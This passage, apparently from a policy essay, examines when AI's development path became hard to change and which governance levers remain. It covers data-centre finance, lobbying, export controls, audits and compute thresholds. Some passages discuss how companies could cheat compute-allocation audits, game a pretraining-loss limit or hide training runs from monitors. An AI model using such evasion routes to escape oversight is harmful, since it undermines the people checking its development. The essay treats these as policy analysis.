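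Published papers have meanwhile become a poorer guide to what companies are doing. The share of conference papers with an author from industry has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar fall in the share with industry funding, even as other researchers engaged with such papers more. Developers also kept the training code secret for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether companies are exploring more alternatives than they used to, or fewer.

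### Shared forecasts and the race with China

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a new generation of data centres needs investment from a power company, a chip maker and a memory maker. Each must spend $10 billion, and will earn $15 billion if the other two also invest but nothing if either does not. Investing makes sense only if the chance that both others invest is above two-thirds. If each company thinks each of the others has an independent 75% chance of investing, the chance that both invest is 56%, so none of them invests. If a widely believed forecast raises the 75% to 85%, the chance that both invest rises to 72% and all three do.

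In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. For decades, equipment makers and chip designers used this forecast to plan for the expected date of each new generation, which helped the necessary parts to be ready on time. The scaling laws give AI's investors a similar forecast to plan around.

Companies can build data centres because they believe the demand will come, but customers may not pay enough to use them, as telecoms companies found with their fibre networks.

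Rivalry with China strengthens these expectations, because each country's building gives the other a reason to build. Companies can also use the rivalry as an argument when dealing with governments. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built*, describes an "economic blueprint" that OpenAI published a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration. In it, OpenAI asked for access to American intelligence about foreign rivals to keep the United States ahead of China. OpenAI also proposed that companies voluntarily help the government test AI models, under an arrangement that would override state requirements.

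Glickman, Kak and Myers West object to this reasoning in an article for AI Now, a research institute that Kak and Myers West direct. They argue that treating AI as an arms race makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic. They add that governments that promoted national monopolies in the past did not reliably get a competitive economy or lasting jobs.

Recent figures partly support their second point. Quartz reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, although private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison understates China's effort, since Stanford HAI estimates that government funds there put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Supporters of the race can also argue that such a small lead is a reason to build faster.

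Even if they are right, that does not mean the companies should be free of conditions. A government that wants more computing power can still require safety tests or make companies reserve a share of the capacity for universities. The United States has itself cited the race with China as a reason to limit which chips Nvidia, a leading company, may sell there.

### Lobbying, subsidies and their opponents

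AI companies began spending seriously on politics only recently. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent far more, roughly $24 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many other subjects. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry is divided on regulation, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who want stronger safety rules.

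States compete for data centres by exempting the centres' equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year, and the campaign group Good Jobs First found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. Because owners replace the equipment every few years, an exemption that covers replacements keeps costing the state money long after construction ends.

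Politicians usually justify these subsidies by the jobs they expect. Salvaggio reports that OpenAI promised 4,000 direct jobs per state from its proposed five-gigawatt sites, and many more in construction and local services. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, so one such site would cost $205 billion, or about $51 million for each direct job. Most other investments of that size would employ more people once complete.

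Savers and lenders also have a stake in the industry, often without having chosen it. The five most valuable companies on Moggi's list for 2025 all depend heavily on AI, so any pension fund that tracks the stock market has a good deal of money in AI companies. A fund with 60% of its assets in shares, and 30% of those shares in AI companies, would lose 9% of its assets if the AI companies lost half their value. Bondholders such as those who financed Hyperion depend on continued rent payments. Few of these people lobby for AI, but a government would have to consider their losses before adopting a measure likely to cause a crash.

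Electricity customers are among the main opponents. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing generating capacity for 2025–26. Customers pay this through their bills whether or not they use AI. Residents near proposed sites also object to noise, water use and new power plants, and in Louisiana local groups have gone to court over Entergy's plans.

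Unions are divided over AI. Construction unions generally welcome data centres, which give electricians and pipefitters years of work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring writers to use it.

Authors and artists have mostly turned to the courts. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement compensated authors without stopping such training. Payments on this scale may help the largest developers, because a university or a small company could not afford them.

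### What these interests protect

Very little of this political effort depends on a particular technical method. Companies ask for electricity, permits, tax relief and lighter regulation, which would be as useful for a hybrid model as for a transformer. Entergy would sell the same power, and Hyperion's bondholders would receive the same rent, whichever type of model the data centre ran.

The companies have also been willing to drop methods themselves. Alibaba dropped full attention in most of Qwen3.5's layers, and OpenAI hopes to drop the chat window. General Electric is a precedent from the electrical industry. It absorbed Edison's company in 1892 and went on to sell alternating-current equipment, so the business survived the move away from Edison's direct current.

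Some people and companies have a stake in one method. An engineer who has spent years writing attention kernels would lose from a radical change of method, as would a start-up whose chip runs only transformers. But these groups are small, and the engineer could probably learn other skills.

The wider coalition would have more to fear from a method that needed very little computing power. A large developer might welcome such a method at first, because it could serve more customers from the same data centres. But if demand did not grow enough to fill them, utilities would have surplus power plants, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and small competitors could manage without a hyperscaler's money. The coalition's members share an interest in AI that needs a great deal of computing power, and in the position of the companies that own that computing power. Changing the type of model would not by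 itself affect local residents. If Meta replaced the transformer models in its Richland Parish data centre with others that used as much electricity, a family living beside a gas plant there would notice no difference.

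## When AI's course became hard to change

The interests that now favour large-scale computing barely existed in 2012, so changing AI's course would have been easy, but few people saw a reason to do it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, had described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

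Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design or use fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Later, everyone could see the harm, but it was difficult to fix. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that mature technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many others.

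Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and correct. Croy objects that this property costs money, and that people who don't yet know a technology's effects also can't tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy also thinks the dilemma makes knowledge sound too much like something people either have or lack. The effects of an electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the first cars had been, because people already knew what cars did.

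Some of AI's effects were easy to foresee. An engineer in 2020 could have worked out how much electricity a data centre ten times larger would need. It was much harder to guess that users would protest when OpenAI retired a chatbot they liked. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, similarly finds that regulators have coped well with new technologies whose risks came from familiar flows of energy and pollutants. They have had more trouble when the risks depended on how people would respond, or when a technology's capabilities were broad and loosely defined.

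### Which feature, for whom, and at what cost

Whether cars were hard to change once millions were on the road depends on which feature someone wanted to change. Governments still took lead out of petrol and required cleaner engines, and they did not have to undo the suburbs to do so.

The term "AI" needs the same care because it covers so much. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or generate text. A message format that nearly every chatbot shares does not constrain a protein model.

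The answer also depends on who has to make the change. Google can train its best models without CUDA, but a university group with an unusual design may not be able to afford to do so.

A choice can stay easy to reverse for some time. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT a month after its release, as it had planned. The chat format became hard to withdraw only after competitors and outside developers had built on it. The date that matters for Collingridge's dilemma is when reversal became difficult, which may be years after the original choice.

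### How AI looked in 2021

In 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, Vannuccini and Prytkova published an assessment of AI as a large technical system. They placed AI between two of Hughes's phases, innovation and the later phase of growth, competition and consolidation. They called the system "messy" because nobody had settled its standards, its overall design or who owned the data. They thought it already had strong momentum, because companies and governments were rushing to join in and the press was reporting each advance. They advised policymakers to look for forking points, where development could still go more than one way, before the system gained too much momentum to correct.

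They saw several such forks. One was whether a few large companies or many small ones would build the system. A few now dominate work at the frontier, although many others build applications on their models. Another was whether AI would run in the cloud (large shared data centres) or at the "edge" (users' own devices). Most of the work went to the cloud. They also contrasted public collections of data with markets where owners would sell access. Neither became the main source, and developers instead gathered much of their text without asking, which led to lawsuits such as the one Anthropic settled with authors.

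The outcome differed most from their expectations on whether AI would be specialised or general. In 2021 they described neural networks as tied to particular tasks, and listed overspecialisation among the reverse salients. Overspecialisation discouraged chip makers, who would have to spend heavily to design hardware for algorithms that had few users and were soon replaced. Language models largely removed this problem. One kind of network could translate, write software and answer questions, which gave chip makers a single large market.

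Vannuccini and Prytkova also doubted that building ever larger models was wise. They compared models' accuracy with their size on two tests, recognising images and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that each extra parameter added less accuracy than the one before. These diminishing returns were real, but accuracy on a single task could not show how many other tasks a larger model could do, and that range turned out to be much of its commercial value.

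In 2021 one could still say that AI had close substitutes and was rarely essential to the firms that used it. Most of those firms could have gone back to older methods. A company like Harvey can't do that today, because its product for lawyers would have little to offer without language models.

### Five candidate dates

In 2012, the Toronto group's victory in the image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to train neural networks on GPUs. It left nearly everything else open, including which type of network to use and what products to sell. Combining learning from data with explicit logical rules was a plausible alternative, which some researchers still pursue. Trying it would have cost a laboratory little, since the winning network had needed only two gaming cards. Researchers did not have much to lose by changing course until long after the contest.

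When Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, other developers could ignore it, and recurrent networks remained in use. The obvious alternative was a recurrent network redesigned to train in parallel, which linear attention later made possible. Developers have since adopted hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers, which shows that the 2017 choice was partly reversible.

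In 2020, the scaling laws and GPT-3 gave developers a reason to expect that larger budgets would reliably produce better models. Vannuccini and Prytkova noted that GPT-3 was 100 times larger than models released two years earlier. Spending ever more on computing power became the established strategy, though the products and the positions of most of today's leading companies were still undecided. Developers could instead have put more effort into small, efficient models, or into federated learning, in which many devices share the work of training.

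*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) argues that the strategy then shaped industry standards, teaching and research priorities, which biased engineers and policymakers towards methods that use a lot of computing power. It cites DeepSeek, which matched comparable models with a fraction of the computing power, as evidence that "bigger is better" was a strategic choice. DeepSeek shows that a more efficient method existed by the time it used one, but not that anyone could have found that method in 2020. A more efficient method also doesn't necessarily end the pursuit of scale, because a richer company can use it to train a larger model.

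ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made chat the usual form of an AI product and showed that it had a mass market. Users could still change provider, and developers could still change everything behind the text box. One alternative was to put AI inside existing tools. GitHub Copilot, which did this for programmers, was already on sale. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center favours a larger change, with funders moving from centralised general intelligence to systems that help people cooperate, in the tradition of Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. Those systems would probably have needed a lot of public or charitable money to compete.

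In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that fears about safety have taken over the public debate at least once a year since then, but the leading developers have kept building larger systems. Stopping may already have become too expensive, or the people who could have stopped may not have believed the warnings.

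The AI infrastructure build-out of 2025–2026 is the first of these events that would be expensive to undo physically. Owners will find it hard to abandon the sites, debts and generators, but they can still choose different chips and models, and much of the planned capacity has not been built yet. The companies could have expanded more slowly and paid for it from operating income.

| Layer | When leaving became expensive | What is hard to change | What is still open |
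|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | 2025–2026 | Long leases, debts and new power plants | Whether owners re-equip, and how much more they build |
| Chips and software | Gradually after 2012 | Small research groups' reliance on CUDA | Which chips the largest buyers use |
| Model architecture | From about 2018, but never completely | Layers, tokens and a separate training phase | How much full attention to keep |
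| Interface | 2023 | The message list that programs send | What users see, and whose model replies |
| Organisations | 2020–2025 | Plans and finances that assume ever more computing power | Which companies lead, and what they sell |

No single year fits every row of the table. The feature that best fits the description "AI's course" is the reliance on ever more computing power, because the data centres, the chip makers and the largest developers all depend on it. Developers could have dropped it cheaply in 2020, but doing so became expensive, mainly after 2022, as they borrowed and built on the assumption that it would continue.

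### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power went through a similar sequence. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Its main rivals used heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and paid for much of its development.

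The Navy's programme led directly to civilian nuclear power. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran it, wanted a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and proposed the civilian station at Shippingport as a fallback that would keep the research going. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do more research before building the station, but was overruled. By the end of 1960, 13 nuclear ships had been launched and 33 more were under construction. By then, Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or begun eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

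In 1963 General Electric announced a fixed-price plant at Oyster Creek, promising electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the Commission's estimate of the previous year. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Americans and Europeans took reassurance from each other's interest. Buyers relied heavily on promises. The average reactor they ordered in 1968 was rated at 926 megawatts, although no light-water reactor larger than 200 megawatts had yet run for a full year.

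Experience then widened the gap. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12% and completing the second cut it by another 4%. To compete with a third light-water plant, the first plant of a rival design would therefore have had to be about 16% cheaper to build than the first light-water plant. Few rivals could have proved such an advantage in advance. A 1954 review put the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for one light-water design, 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor, and warned that even the largest of these differences might lie within the margin of error.

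In Cowan's account, light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay that links the case to Hughes's technological momentum, goes further, stating that light water blocked safer and cheaper alternatives. Cowan's evidence offers some support on performance, since heavy-water reactors had the better operating record up to 1987. The safety claim is harder to judge. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of the dilemma, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management, because engineers added several layers of protection and operators learned from minor failures. The industry became safer without changing its main type of reactor.

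AI resembles this history in some ways. GPUs also started in another market, computer games, and data centre investors also commit money long before they know the results. But a utility that ordered a new reactor had to wait years to find out how well it worked, and was then committed to it for decades. An AI developer can test a new design on a small model within weeks, and can convert some layers of a finished transformer without discarding the rest. The comparison fits best for the gas plants that utilities are building for data centres.

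### The problem of hindsight

Turning points often look decisive only afterwards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. An observer then might well have seen the submarine reactor as a sideline. If gas cooling had won, historians would now be explaining why that outcome was settled early.

Arthur's model makes this objection precise. In the earlier worked example, where the two barriers are 42 adoptions apart, each adoption, from the first to the one that completes the lock-in, changes a technology's chance of winning by 1/42, or 2.4 percentage points. No single adoption decides the result, though a historian might choose the last moment when the technologies were level as the turning point.

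Real events vary more in size, and ChatGPT's launch surely mattered more than an ordinary product release. Even so, the best protection against hindsight is to check what people thought beforehand. OpenAI's employees did not expect ChatGPT to last, and Vannuccini and Prytkova did not foresee that language models would become so general. But Vannuccini and Prytkova did notice in 2021 that the pursuit of size was crowding out alternatives. This makes 2020 a stronger candidate for when AI's course became hard to change than it would be if people had only noticed later.

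The advice to keep options open is also hard to apply. Croy points out that every decision closes some options and creates others, and that people can often tell only in retrospect which ones were valuable.

### Whether the course is still open

Some researchers think there is still plenty of time to shape AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI will be transformative but expect people and organisations to limit how fast this happens. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence would overcome these limits.

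Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related case against forecasts that people will lose control of society gradually and irreversibly, with each change reinforcing the next and nobody mounting serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against changes they dislike, and thinks AI's development may therefore branch or even reverse. The 2023 writers' strike, a small example, changed how studios may use AI but had no obvious effect on how developers build it.

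Slow adoption leaves time to decide how hospitals or courts will use AI, but the underlying technology can become hard to change long before they adopt it. American utilities had largely abandoned direct current by 1910, when most homes still had no electricity. Developers likewise built data centres without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. However, if customers adopt AI more slowly than lenders expect, the money for further building may run out, which would change AI's course.

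Others think that competition is closing off the alternatives. Sinha quotes President Trump saying at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins". A government that believes this will see slowing down unilaterally as defeat, even if changing course is technically easy. Competition can also produce alternatives, as DeepSeek's cheaper methods show, but competitors have little reason to choose one whose only advantage is being safer or better for the public.

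The time available may also be short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to begin with transparency laws and use the evidence these produce to write stricter ones, but he also expects "powerful AI" within a year or two. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the publication Transformer, argues that this step-by-step approach is too slow for that timetable. Amodei is cautious because he thinks detailed rules written too early may achieve little, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma.

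Automated AI research would make the timing worse. Suppose a law takes three years to go from the first evidence to enforcement. If AI systems double the pace of research, the law will apply to models that are six years of progress, at today's rate, ahead of the ones lawmakers studied. Automation could also make AI's methods easier to change, because agents can rewrite kernels and test new designs that engineers have no time for. But the companies that own those agents would decide what they work on, and would probably start with whatever served their existing plans. New power plants and chip factories would still take years to build.

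Governments can sometimes act much faster when a single company runs a model on servers it controls. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* treats the episode as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. However, the order restricted the use of two finished models and did not stop anyone from training the next ones. It would also have had little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

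## What path dependence means for governing AI

Governance leverage is how much a public decision can change AI's course for a given cost. Momentum affects it in two opposite ways.

On one view, momentum reduces governments' leverage, so they should act early. In Arthur's model, a small subsidy can tip the outcome at the start but changes nobody's choice after lock-in. The Collingridge dilemma describes a similar loss of control. On the other view, momentum creates leverage. A government that wanted to supervise neural networks in 2012 would have had to find individual researchers using gaming graphics cards. Today it can find a 200-megawatt data center campus by its electricity use, then license, tax or inspect it, or refuse it power. It can also pressure the few companies that make the chips and memory.

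Early action matters most when the goal is to change which methods developers use, because each developer who adopts the established method makes it cheaper for the next. Delay does less harm when the goal is to supervise or limit large-scale computing, or to make its owners pay for the power lines they need, because those goals were hard to pursue before large sites existed.

Preventing anyone from training a dangerous model is harder, because infrastructure reveals training only if it needs a large site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, drawing about 45 megawatts with cooling. With 10²⁵ operations, it would take 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would be easy to overlook. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, 龙 quotes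 a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on during a pause might take the lead.

Research is harder to hide than a single training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and synthetic data (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Finding a more efficient method may therefore require a large computing site, even if copying the method does not.

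### Permits, power and moratoria

A data centre cannot open without a grid connection or its own generators, and usually needs several permits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, used a financial model to estimate what different setbacks would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over its lifetime:

| Setback | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
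| Opening a year late | More than $500 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | Less than a year's delay |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $300 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $170 million |

An authority that can delay a project has more leverage than one that can only withdraw a tax break. If approval a year sooner is worth $500 million to a developer, it should accept conditions costing $50 million, such as paying for grid upgrades and letting inspectors meter the site. But a developer that can get power just as quickly in another state will not pay much for faster approval.

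New York has tried a general pause. On 4 June the legislature passed a one-year halt on data centre permits, along with measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that blocks new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. The pause can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, and Maine's approved a moratorium that its governor vetoed, but most limits in force are municipal.

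It is too early to tell what New York's pause has achieved. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects were seeking grid connections in the state, and not all of them were data centres. Even if they all were, they would amount to less than 7% of the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects nationally by 2032, and developers can move some of them elsewhere. The order also does not apply to existing sites, and a new site just under 50 megawatts could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. A state moratorium is therefore a weak way to slow AI, but it is a reasonable way to protect a local grid if officials use the time to write conditions for later projects. Hochul's wider package would make the largest developers contribute to grid upgrades and put their tax incentives under review.

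In his American Heritage interview, Hughes cites the small-town councils that held up electrification in Victorian England as evidence that people can tame technology. But his work also contains a warning that local vetoes can only stop a project, not produce a better design, as London's fragmented electricity supply showed.

Schön and colleagues would require developers to assess environmental and social risks, and weigh them against the benefits, before releasing a model or undertaking any major expansion of infrastructure. The timing is right for power plants, because the assessment comes before a commitment of several decades. The case for requiring an assessment before a model's release is weaker, because a developer can withdraw or replace a model it runs on its own servers.

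### Export controls

Export controls restrict supply, so they work when a few companies make something that buyers cannot get elsewhere. They take effect quickly because customs officials and manufacturers can apply them without the buyer's cooperation. But they gradually lose power because they push customers towards substitutes, as they have pushed Chinese developers towards Huawei. A government that wants something in return for lifting a chip control should therefore negotiate before the substitute is good enough.

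Export controls are easier to reverse than most policy tools. One made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice that Willison quotes.

### Purchasing, portability and research money

Public purchasing works best when a government is a large customer of a young industry. In 1962 the US government bought almost all the integrated circuits that American companies made, and the Navy's orders similarly helped light-water reactors. No government is that large a customer in AI, where five companies are spending more than $800 billion this year.

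Governments can still insist on good terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor. A few months later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1, much like the early discounts that Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a technology to offer. An agency can bargain at renewal if it secured the right to take its data and settings with it. Otherwise it may have to pay whatever the vendor asks.

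Portability rules reduce switching costs directly. Under the European Union's Data Act, cloud providers must let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for the switch. This should make it cheaper to move files from one cloud provider to another. The law does little for a research group with its own CUDA kernels, because the right to move code does not make it run on a different kind of chip. A similar rule for AI assistants could require them to export stored memories in a form that competitors can read. Companies would find it easier to comply with such a rule now than after they have built many incompatible memory systems.

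Public research funding can increase the supply of alternatives, and governments can afford useful amounts of it. Suppose an agency wanted to test a new architecture with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the test would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is roughly 830,000 chip-hours, or about $2 million at $2.50 an hour. If immature kernels made the new design run three times slower, the test would cost about $6 million. Ten such tests would still cost less than 1% of the price of one 200-megawatt data center campus and, if published in full, would provide much of the missing evidence on whether the transformer leads on merit.

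This funding may take a long time to pay off. Scientific American traces Tesla's cars back to an international effort on electric vehicles and batteries that began after the 1973 oil embargo. An alternative that nobody needs yet can still be worth funding, because waiting until conditions change will leave too little time to develop it.

### Liability and audit

Liability makes a developer pay for harm without requiring a government to choose the technical method. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker is liable for damage from defects. The rule will remain usable if developers replace the transformer, because courts examine what went wrong, not how many operations the training took. Liability works best when the victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay. A company worth $10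 billion has little more financial reason to avoid an accident that costs $200 billion than one that costs $20 billion. Court cases also take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

Audits can work sooner if auditors see enough evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines how far AI was speeding up research at the company. The report presents its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they cannot check. If the law required audits, it could also require that the full evidence go to a regulator bound to secrecy. Voluntary access does not guarantee this.

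Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing how companies use the chips they already own. Each company would log its chip-hours by type of work, and auditors would check how much went into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. This approach gets information from existing infrastructure without requiring any of it to close. They concede that the basic version would fail against companies determined to cheat, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company that reports 20% might really be using 26%, almost a third more than it reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes similar measures, covering how companies allocate compute, how much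 AI research AI itself does and how well people oversee AI agents.

### When change is cheaper

A requirement can be cheap or very expensive depending on when it takes effect. Suppose a government wants every accelerator to have tamper-resistant metering that existing chips lack. If owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, a rule for new chips alone covers 60% of the stock after three years and all of it after five, without forcing anyone to discard chips early. If the rule applied to all chips at once, the 200-megawatt campus would lose about $2.8 billion, because its equipment cost $5.6 billion and was on average half used up. Announcing a requirement a few years ahead gets most of the benefit for a small part of the cost, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

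| Decision | When it next comes up |
|---|---|
| Seven gas plants in Louisiana | A vote planned for 16 December 2026, then perhaps not for decades |
| Chips in a typical data centre | About every five years |
| Meta's first leases at Hyperion | 2033 |
| Architecture of a leading model | Whenever a developer trains a new one from scratch |
| Message format for chat | No regular occasion |

Governments should therefore spend most of their early effort on choices that rarely come up again, such as those about power plants. A government that wanted to revisit the message format would have to prompt a review itself, for example by asking a standards body to conduct one.

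A renewal date helps only if somebody has prepared another option. Meta can leave Hyperion in 2033, but that date will be of little use to Louisiana unless state officials have decided by then who would pay for the unused generators.

### Training compute as a legal yardstick

Rules are path dependent too. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use its threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds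 the European threshold but is only 12% of the American one.

Legislators had good reasons to choose training compute as a threshold. A developer knows it before training starts, it is a single number, and in 2023 it was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Once one law used it, other legislators could copy it, and companies could build their compliance around it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the bill.

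The compute threshold works only if compute tracks capability. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay there without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. Better algorithms explain most of this. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ would be about 100 times below what leading models use.

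Because SB 53 relies on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, it covers companies better than models. A developer with revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But it must report new models and serious incidents only for models above the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on this threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

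Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, which would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets the decline for 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). If it falls by a factor of six, the cut offsets it for about 15 months. A lower threshold also covers more small developers, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's warning that the cost of compliance could help their richer competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that many of the regulations the company favours exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Such exemptions would address much of Sacks's objection. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic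 believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures.

The disclosure matters even more for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) points to a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help people whom nobody is monitoring. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the most capable Claude models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, which would leave some margin for monitoring. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this, because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

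OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different yardstick, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. Figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article show why:

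| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on pre-training loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because most of o3's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They would still accept a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme.

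Any fixed numerical limit can also go out of date quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one.

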